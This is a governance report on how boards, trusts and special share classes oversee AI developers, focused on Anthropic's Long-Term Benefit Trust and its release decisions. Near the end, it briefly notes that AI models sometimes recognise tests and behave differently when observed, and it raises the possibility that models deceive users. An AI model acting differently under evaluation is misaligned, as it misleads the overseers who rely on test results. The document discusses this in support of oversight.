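# Safety expertise on AI company boards, and how trust control affects safety decisions

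## How boards, trusts and special shares control an AI company

Company law puts a board of directors in charge of an AI developer. The board chooses the chief executive, whose staff build, test and release AI models. Shareholders normally choose the board, but two leading developers have changed this so that people with no financial stake can put safety ahead of profit. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the directors. Who should sit on the bodies that oversee AI developers, do they need to know how AI systems fail, and does it matter for safety who appoints them?

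How boards, trusts and special shares control an AI company depends largely on ordinary corporate law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state where Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated.

### What directors do and what they see

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies nearly always do the latter. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, directors set and oversee long-term plans, hire and fire the top executives, and approve major transactions. They act by majority vote, so one safety expert on a board of seven can argue against a release but cannot stop it alone. However, a board may delegate its powers to a committee, which in Delaware can consist of a single director, so a company could in principle give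 one expert the whole board's authority over model releases.

Delaware's statute sets almost no requirements for directors beyond being human. A company's charter or bylaws may add other qualifications, so a company could require safety expertise on its board, but the statute does not make it do so.

Directors learn most of what they know about the company from management, which decides which test results to send to the board, when, and in how much detail. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors should read what management gives them critically, according to *The Delaware Way*, but courts step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A director who cannot interpret a model's test results can therefore meet the legal standard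 by asking someone who can. The standard hardly addresses whether that director would notice that a test was missing.

One remedy is to give the board a second source of information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI companies set up a unit that checks whether their risk controls work and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. Schuett also warned that management can capture such a unit, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a control that does not work. The need for expertise therefore remains, but shifts from the board to the auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that the quality of the assurance depends on how much technical information the auditors can see. Few developers have promised anything like this. Stelling, Murray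 and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety rules of 12 companies and gave seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, zero for internal audit. These scores cover only what the companies published, and their practice may be better or worse.

### Whom directors answer to

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of a person who looks after something on behalf of others. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. It includes a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks and pay attention to its reports. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. If they have met both duties, courts will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly, a presumption called the business judgment rule.

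In an ordinary corporation, these duties require directors to seek to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders. Directors may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

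Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender, rather than an AI company. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a financing that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, relying on a rule for ordinary corporations that directors who sell control must get the best price they reasonably can. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held PBC directors have no such single aim, because they must balance all three interests. The court then dismissed the claims under a provision that protects any PBC director whose decision is informed, disinterested and not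 so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

Under that reasoning, an AI developer's board could hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous. The board would also be protected if it considered the danger and released the model anyway. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sound legal advice, but a board could follow it fully and still give safety very little weight.

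Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing requirement. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the company or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director who holds a large amount of the company's stock can still count as disinterested when weighing profit against safety.

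Anthropic made much the same point when it announced its trust. The company wrote that PBC status permits directors to consider the public but leaves them accountable only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. It therefore set up the trust as an unusual kind of shareholder.

### Votes without wealth

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights if its charter states each class's powers, as the Delaware Code requires. One class may have the right to elect particular directors, in which case only its holders vote on removing those directors without cause.

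Suppose a company has five directors, ten million ordinary shares and 100 special shares, and its charter lets the holders of the special shares elect three directors. Whoever holds those 100 shares controls a majority of the board with about 0.001% of the stock. The charter can also remove most of the special shares' claim on profits, so that investors keep nearly all of the money.

"Trust ownership" of an AI company usually means an arrangement like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds a special class of shares, the Class T stock. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe the stock's financial claim as very small. A related device is the golden share, a single nominal share that can outvote all the others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raised the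 idea of placing one in a trust run by a representative sample of the public.

The right to elect directors does not include the right to decide whether a model is released. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and do not take instructions from whoever elected them. A trust that objected to a release would have to persuade the directors it had chosen, or replace them and wait for the new ones to overrule the chief executive. The model could be released before that happened. Delaware law allows a company's charter to assign some of the board's powers to someone else, so founders who wanted a faster way to stop a release could use the charter to grant a veto.

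### Who can enforce the promise

Trustees and nonprofit directors can neglect their mission as company directors can, so it matters who may take them to court.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees fail in their duties. A purpose trust has no such people, so Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust's founding document names or, failing that, a court appoints. The document may give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Unless the document allows it, someone who has only the general public's interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer. The trust's founder may also sue under Delaware law, according to Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025).

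A charitable trust also serves a purpose, but one that the law recognises as charitable, and the state attorney general can enforce the trust. The same is true of a nonprofit organised as a charitable corporation, which has its own board and may control a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Donors traditionally could not sue over a completed gift unless they had reserved the right to, according to a Connecticut ruling quoted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*.

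Who enforces the trust matters considerably for an AI developer. An attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts, has no shares in the company and may answer to voters, but has many other charities to supervise and no particular reason to understand AI. The drafters of a purpose trust can choose anyone to enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that the enforcers of Anthropic's trust include the company itself and sufficiently large groups of its long-standing shareholders. These parties have a strong reason to act if trustees neglect investors, but less reason to act if trustees neglect the public.

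### How a model reaches release

Boards and trusts matter to safety only if they can affect decisions about models. Most leading developers now describe how they make these decisions in a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to build or release them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

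The process starts with tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and the results can change the terms of release. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, that finding required stronger safeguards.

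Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, the company's own experts draft a risk report, which assesses the severe risks of its models, and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the trust receive the report and the internal criticism only after that decision. Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so Anthropic can release a model between reports. However, it must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

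Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a risk report when the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and they may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do. The board and the trust could therefore vote before reading an independent opinion, though Anthropic says it hopes to reverse that order.

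Elsewhere the board often has a smaller role. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and the Korean company Naver 90% for oversight by a board-level risk committee, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine companies 10% or less. OpenAI's framework let its board reverse management decisions. These scores date from 2025, before Anthropic's current policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its rules by August 2026.

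The table sets out where someone outside management could intervene in a typical release. Not every company provides for each of these interventions.

| Stage | Who acts | What a director or trustee could do | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluation and security staff | Directors could ask for more tests or outside testers | Which dangers the tests miss, and how a model's test results can mislead |
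| Risk report | Internal experts | Directors could read the internal criticism; trustees could request outside review | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Sign-off | Chief executive and a safety officer | Directors could require a board vote in advance for certain models | Which decisions are serious enough to bring to the board |
| Board review | The board or its committee | Directors could approve, delay or reverse the release | How safeguards might fail, and what a delay would achieve |
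| After release | Executives and monitoring staff | Directors could restrict the model or dismiss the chief executive; trustees could replace directors | Whether an incident reflects bad luck or bad judgment |

The trustees can act mostly at the end of the process, when they are judging people more than models. This requires less technical knowledge than a release decision, but they still need some, because a trustee who cannot tell a careful risk report from a careless one will struggle to judge the directors who accepted it.

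### What counts as safety expertise

The term "AI safety expert" covers several occupations. Alignment researchers, for example, study whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended, so they would be the people to question a claim that a model has no tendency to deceive its users. Questioning such a claim gets harder as models improve. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, in which case the evidence itself could be suspect.

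Evaluation specialists design the tests of a model's abilities and know how those tests can go wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and counting the best attempt. It judged the resulting risk to be low. A director without a background in testing would probably not have known to ask whether the tests used these techniques. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to understand how evaluations can mislead, but the governance section of its policy sets no such requirement for the directors and trustees who receive the reports.

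Security specialists protect models from theft and misuse, including by the company's own staff. Anthropic recommends that AI companies' controls on their most capable systems restrain even the chief executive, and almost no one but the board can insist on that.

Two other kinds of experience come from outside AI. Safety engineers in aviation or nuclear power are used to deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. AI companies are weak at this, and all 12 in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. But aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from accidents, and some AI accidents might be too large to learn from. Specialists in risk oversight, such as a former chair of a bank's risk committee, know how to run audits and get straight answers from executives.

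Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 companies. It would reach 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They tentatively suggest that good governance methods already exist in other industries and AI companies have not adopted them, while methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, a veteran of bank supervision could considerably improve an AI company's board without knowing much about AI, but would still need somebody else to judge whether the numbers in a risk report were meaningful.

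## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its legal design and powers

Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 public share sale describe the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in much more detail than the company had given before. Under the terms in those filings, the trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control the vote that elects the other three and settles most other shareholder matters. Neither vote decides whether Anthropic releases a model.

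### The 2023 design and the reasons for it

Anthropic's argument for the trust began with externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, Anthropic wrote, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for taking a risk. The company expected AI to produce unusually large externalities, and thought laws and social norms had not caught up. It expected the trustees to deal with extreme events, not ordinary commercial decisions. They could, for example, make sure executives had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant reaching the market second.

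In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee would not elect its first director until 2023, and the company spent the interim looking for flaws in the design with outside lawyers. The result was a purpose trust with five trustees, who hold the Class T stock, have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Sitting trustees choose new ones, much as a nonprofit hospital's directors do, according to Morley and colleagues. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, so the people the trust oversees can comment on new trustees but not vote on them.

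The trust's power grew in stages. Trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money, and a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic chose stages because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and believed that young companies work best with few people to consult. The board had some influence over the timetable. An earlier version of the charter, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set a milestone of $6 billion in funds raised, which counted from the date the board determined that the company had reached it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and that the board has since grown to seven.

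Trustees need to know how the company is doing in order to choose its directors. According to Morley and colleagues, they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a request that would take clearly unreasonable effort. This right is broad, but trustees need to know what to ask for in order to use it.

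The Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the charter in force in October 2026, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elected, but not the power to stop a transfer themselves.

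### Five classes of shares

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, set out five classes of stock. According to Zinner, the final prospectus in November kept the same division of power between the founders and the trust.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
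| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other three directors | None |
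| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' 50.1% voting share does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. All of them have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could do so without losing their voting majority. Issuing new stock does not dilute it either. The company asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

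The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to general shareholder matters, on which the trust has no vote, but not to the election of the four Class T directors. For some decisions, including mergers, Delaware law generally requires approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock. Either the trust's directors, voting together, or the founders could therefore block a sale of the company, but neither group could force one through alone.

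The trust's hold on its four seats is slightly weaker than it appears. Zinner and Sharma (2026) note in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the charter attaches an additional approval requirement to one of them. If someone outside the trust withheld that approval, the trustees could fill only three of the seven seats on their own authority, the same number the founders control, and the trust's majority would depend on a seat it could not fill alone.

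Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because the trust elects most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's usual requirements, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The prospectus requires trustees to notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. The exemption exists because the trust is independent of management, yet it lets a senior executive learn of the trust's own appointments in advance. This gives executives time to lobby against a candidate, though not the power to veto one.

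### When the founders leave or the trust's stock ends

The founders vote their special share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the three general directors, and the trust would still elect its four.

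At that point the board would also become staggered. Directors would divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. If the three general directors were spread across the groups, an investor who bought up Anthropic's ordinary shares after the founders had gone would need at least two annual elections to replace them all, and would still face the trust's majority on the board. The trust would be the most powerful body at the company, and its members' knowledge would matter much more than it does while the founders are there.

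The trust's Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the trust losing it. KSL reports that if the stock ended up with someone not bound by the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because members of the public cannot enforce those provisions.

### What the trust agreement adds

The agreement that governs the trust was secret for three years. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later as Exhibit 99.1, along with a separate agreement among the founders, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

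Under the agreement, shareholders need at least 10% of the voting power of the shares outside the trust to take the trustees to court, Sharma reports. An investor or group of investors must have held that much continuously for at least a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

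Ten percent of Anthropic's votes would cost around $90 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That price valued the company's stock at about $1.4 trillion, but Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that the company set up hold about a third of it as non-voting Class N shares. The cost would be somewhat lower if other partners also hold large amounts of Class N. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering could qualify before November 2027. By contrast, $2 million of stock is now enough to sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing requirement.

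The high threshold protects trustees from investors who want to punish them for putting safety before profit. It also prevents almost everyone outside the company from suing trustees who neglect safety. The company and the founders could sue, but they would be asking a court to make their own overseers stricter. The trustees can also enforce the agreement and have perhaps the best reason of any party to do so on the public's behalf, but they would be suing their colleagues.

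Removing a trustee is simpler. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment, so a majority could remove a colleague they had lost confidence in by declining to reappoint them. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four of the trust's five positions were filled, so three votes made a majority. A small body that picks its own members can keep its purpose through many changes at the company, but it can also go on overlooking the same problems. If none of the four trustees knew much about AI safety, for instance, they would have to recognise that gap themselves before anybody could fill it.

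### Changing the trust without its consent

Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo but knew that its first attempt at such a structure might be wrong, so the 2023 terms allowed major changes in several ways. Trustees could agree on a change with the company's shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise as the trust became more powerful.

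Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* tentatively suggests that figures in an earlier charter may be related. That charter gave two options. One required consent from the holders of the founders' stock, half of the Series A preferred shares (issued to early investors), and three quarters of the voting power of the other preferred shares. The other required 85% of all voting power, excluding the Class T stock and non-voting preferred shares. However, loops read the charter in force shortly before the offering and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was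 still secret.

The share sale changed who could assemble a supermajority. The old formula relied on preferred shares, and none of the five classes listed in the October filing is preferred. The founders' special share now carries 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can no longer reach any threshold that counts that share unless the founders join them. As an illustration, if the 85% threshold still applied to the general vote, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and the remaining 34.9 would have to come from Class A shareholders, or about 70% of their votes.

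The founders and employees together might be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can do so "with the employees". They would have to change the rules that give the trust its power, because they cannot outvote it when it elects directors. The founders vote only on the other three seats, and the employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter's guide to the filing, describes the subjects of the employees' vote as "specified protections". That would fit a rule that lets the founders weaken the trust only if employees agree.

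Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, and it resembles the 2023 failsafe with employees in place of outside investors. Its details are still inferred, however. It matters a great deal how many employees would have to agree and whether they could block every change to the trust or only some.

If this reading is correct, the trust's independence depends partly on Anthropic's employees. They know the company's models better than almost any shareholder does, and they would probably notice if the founders tried to weaken the trust so they could release something dangerous. But they work for the founders, and many would lose money if a long delay hurt the share price. Rijo reports that they also lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. This rule keeps rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also takes the vote from anyone who leaves over safety concerns and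 joins another AI developer.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Besides electing directors, the trust advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI, according to Anthropic. Popular AI reports that the trustees expressly have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. The Wall Street Journal's description of the trust as able to block important company decisions is therefore too broad, though it does apply to one kind of safety decision.

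The filing describes a release process run by staff and executives. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use. A board committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

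The exception is that the board and the trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could substantially help someone planning an attack, but two rivals already sell models that help nearly as much. Executives might argue that withholding the model would barely reduce the danger and would lose customers to the rivals.

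There are good reasons to take this decision away from executives. The argument is sometimes right, but every company in a race can make it at once, and each would then release a model that it considered too dangerous on its own merits. The argument is also hard for outsiders to check, and tests of Anthropic's own model cannot settle it, because it depends on what rivals' models can do, how well their safeguards work and whether an attacker would switch to them. The trustees need safety expertise most here, because they have to judge the argument themselves, not just the directors who accepted it.

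The rule has weaknesses. Executives oversee the writing of the risk report, so they have considerable influence over which argument it relies on. If it relies on the company's safeguards, they do not need the trust's approval, even when the safeguards are doubtful and the comparison with rivals actually persuaded them. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before proceeding, and how it would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. The rule is also part of a company policy that Anthropic changed in April and July 2026, whereas the trust's right to elect directors is in the charter.

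### Counting the votes

Suppose Anthropic's directors split over safety, with those the trust elected on one side and the rest on the other. Directors do not vote in blocs, and all of them owe their duties to the same company, but this split shows the most that the trust's majority could achieve.

Directors elected by the trust did not always hold that majority in practice. The board had six members in early October 2026, according to loops. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected an investor, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected the other three, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

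| Decision | All seven seats filled | One trust seat empty, under the pre-offering charter | What the trustees could do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Trust-elected directors win 4–3 | A 3–3 tie, so he stays, unless he abstains and loses 3–2 | Fill the empty seat or replace a director |
| Delay a release | Trust-elected directors win 4–3 | A 3–3 tie, which the chief executive breaks | Nothing directly, in most cases |
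| Approve a risk report based on rivals' models | Trust-elected directors can refuse 4–3 | A 3–3 tie, which the chief executive could break in favour | Refuse approval |
| Change the trust's powers | Directors cannot settle it alone | Directors cannot settle it alone | Agree to a change with shareholders, or refuse and risk the failsafe |

The chief executive would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him and could not break the tie. But a tied motion fails, so the directors who wanted to dismiss him would win only if he also stayed out of the original vote. Even then he could remain on the board, because the founders' share would be enough to re-elect him as a director under the new charter.

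The empty seat could have mattered most in a decision to delay a release. With four directors, the trust's side could have ordered a delay over the chief executive's objection. It had only three, so he could have blocked the delay with his casting vote, which he was free to use because he had no obvious personal conflict in an ordinary release decision. He could also have used that vote to give the board's approval to a risk report that half of the directors rejected. The only remaining obstacle would then have been the trust's separate right to refuse, which looks redundant when the trust has a full majority on the board.

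The trust was at least partly responsible for this weakness. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April, and Kreps left in May, so all four of its seats can have been filled for only a few weeks. By early October it had gone months without naming a replacement. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, given the company's importance. But the vacancy still cost them their majority, and careful drafting of the charter cannot prevent that.

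The trustees could also remove and replace a director they had elected, for example one who kept siding with management on releases the trustees thought reckless. The additional approval requirement might hinder this if the director held the seat it applies to. For the other three seats, the trustees would need only to agree among themselves.

### The charge that the trust is powerless

Before Anthropic published any of these terms, AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI developers, argued that the trust might have no real power. Shareholders could apparently change or abolish it, and the company would not say how many shareholders that would take. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough to do so. Even if these investors never used this power, trustees might avoid decisions that could provoke them. AI Lab Watch also suspected that Anthropic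 was keeping the trust agreement secret because its terms would look weak.

The offering has largely removed the worry about large investors, which was reasonable when it was raised. According to the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which have no general vote. The seven business partners that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering also received only Class N shares. Public investors can vote, but according to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder decisions. The trust has also shown that it can elect directors, which AI Lab Watch had noted was unclear.

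AI Lab Watch's point about unused threats has held up better, though the threat would now come from the founders. If they can overrule the trust with employees' help, trustees may hesitate to replace a chief executive who is himself a founder. They might instead press for smaller concessions, such as a delay of a few weeks or another round of testing, which would be hard for outsiders to see. AI Lab Watch accepted that someone might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and did not argue for making the trust as powerful as possible. The founders are an awkward choice for that role because they include the executives whom the trust is supposed to hold to account.

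The trust therefore had real power at the end of 2026. It could change the majority of a board that can dismiss the chief executive, and it could reject one kind of release argument outright. Its position was strong against investors but much less secure against the founders. That may suit a company whose founders care about safety more than its investors do, but it offers less protection if the founders misjudge a model. A reader replying to AI Lab Watch distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. The published terms address much of the first concern, but a well-designed trust can still fail if its members do not recognise a dangerous decision or are reluctant to oppose it.

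Investors can also influence a company without voting. In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss how far a safety mission can withstand the demands of public ownership. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, according to Zinner. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the public copies of the contracts. A delayed model could therefore cost Anthropic some of its financing as well as sales. Zinner adds that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

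Sharma recommends that boards test this in advance by working out what a 90-day delay would cost and whether it would cause a financial crisis. The published figures allow a rough version of this test for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or a little under $18 billion in an average quarter. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. Leaving aside wages and other costs, that would cover more than six quarters of commitments at that rate, even with no revenue from the delayed model. Anthropic's directors would therefore find it difficult to argue, in the next year or so, that the company could not afford to delay a dangerous model.

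## Anthropic's trustees and directors, and their part in safety decisions

In late 2026, no member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had made a career in AI safety, nor had any director the trust had elected. One of the trust's five original members in 2023 was a prominent alignment researcher, but he left in April 2024. Anthropic has made several costly safety decisions since then but has published little about what the trustees or their directors contributed to them.

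### Who the trustees have been

| Trustee | Served | Field | Knowledge relevant to AI safety | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | AI and national security policy | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Alignment research and model evaluation | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
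| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | None specific to AI | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Familiar with debates about AI risk, but not a researcher | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | None specific to AI | Still serving |
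| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | National security policy | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Law and international affairs | Policy on advanced AI models | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economics and central banking | Oversight of financial risk | Still serving |
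| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Astrophysics | Scientific measurement and advice on defence technology | Still serving |

The trust has not had all five members since Matheny left. It had only three from April 2024 to June 2025, and again for much of 2026.

AI safety specialists were never a majority of the trustees, although this history looks like a move from specialists to eminent people from other fields. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, according to press coverage quoted in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and his research centre ran some early tests of whether models could act dangerously on their own. Matheny had run a research agency for the US intelligence services and knew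 AI mainly as a security problem. The other three led charities. Christiano was the only AI safety expert among the five by a strict definition, and a looser one would also include Matheny.

The trust therefore lost its specialists early, about two years before Bernanke joined, and has not replaced them. Both left because of other work on AI. People who know the field well enough to question a risk report often work for a government, a research group or a company whose interests could conflict with Anthropic's, while a retired central banker like Bernanke has fewer such ties.

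Anthropic has given quite different reasons for its later choices. According to Anthropic, Shah said that Fontaine's national security experience would help guide the company as AI affected global security. In announcing Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed law, governance and geopolitical competition, and said the trust's membership reflects AI's effects on global health, international security and society as a whole. Anthropic also reported that Shah praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" in running the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and called that the standard the trust looks for. None of these reasons concerns how AI models fail or how to test them.

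Stubbs comes closest. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised him for following evidence against the prevailing view of his field (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He has recently written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models answer the same question differently each time.

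This background should help with risk reports, which are largely arguments from measurements. A scientist who has spent years looking for errors in faint signals from supernovae is likely to ask how far a test result can be trusted. But astronomy does not prepare someone for test subjects that may behave differently when observed. AI models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and someone new to the field would need to learn how much that can distort the results.

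Bernanke's experience is also useful because he has seen how an institution full of experts can miss a serious risk. He is best known for leading the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, but he also led it in the two years before, when it underestimated the danger from risky mortgages.

### A governance body or a safety body

After reading Anthropic's October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If Anthropic wanted to drop a rule requiring it to pause development when its safeguards fall behind, a good governance body would check that the right people approved the change, that nobody had a conflict of interest and that the company explained the change honestly. A safety body would also ask whether dropping the rule makes a catastrophe more likely, and would need enough technical knowledge to disagree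 with the company's answer.

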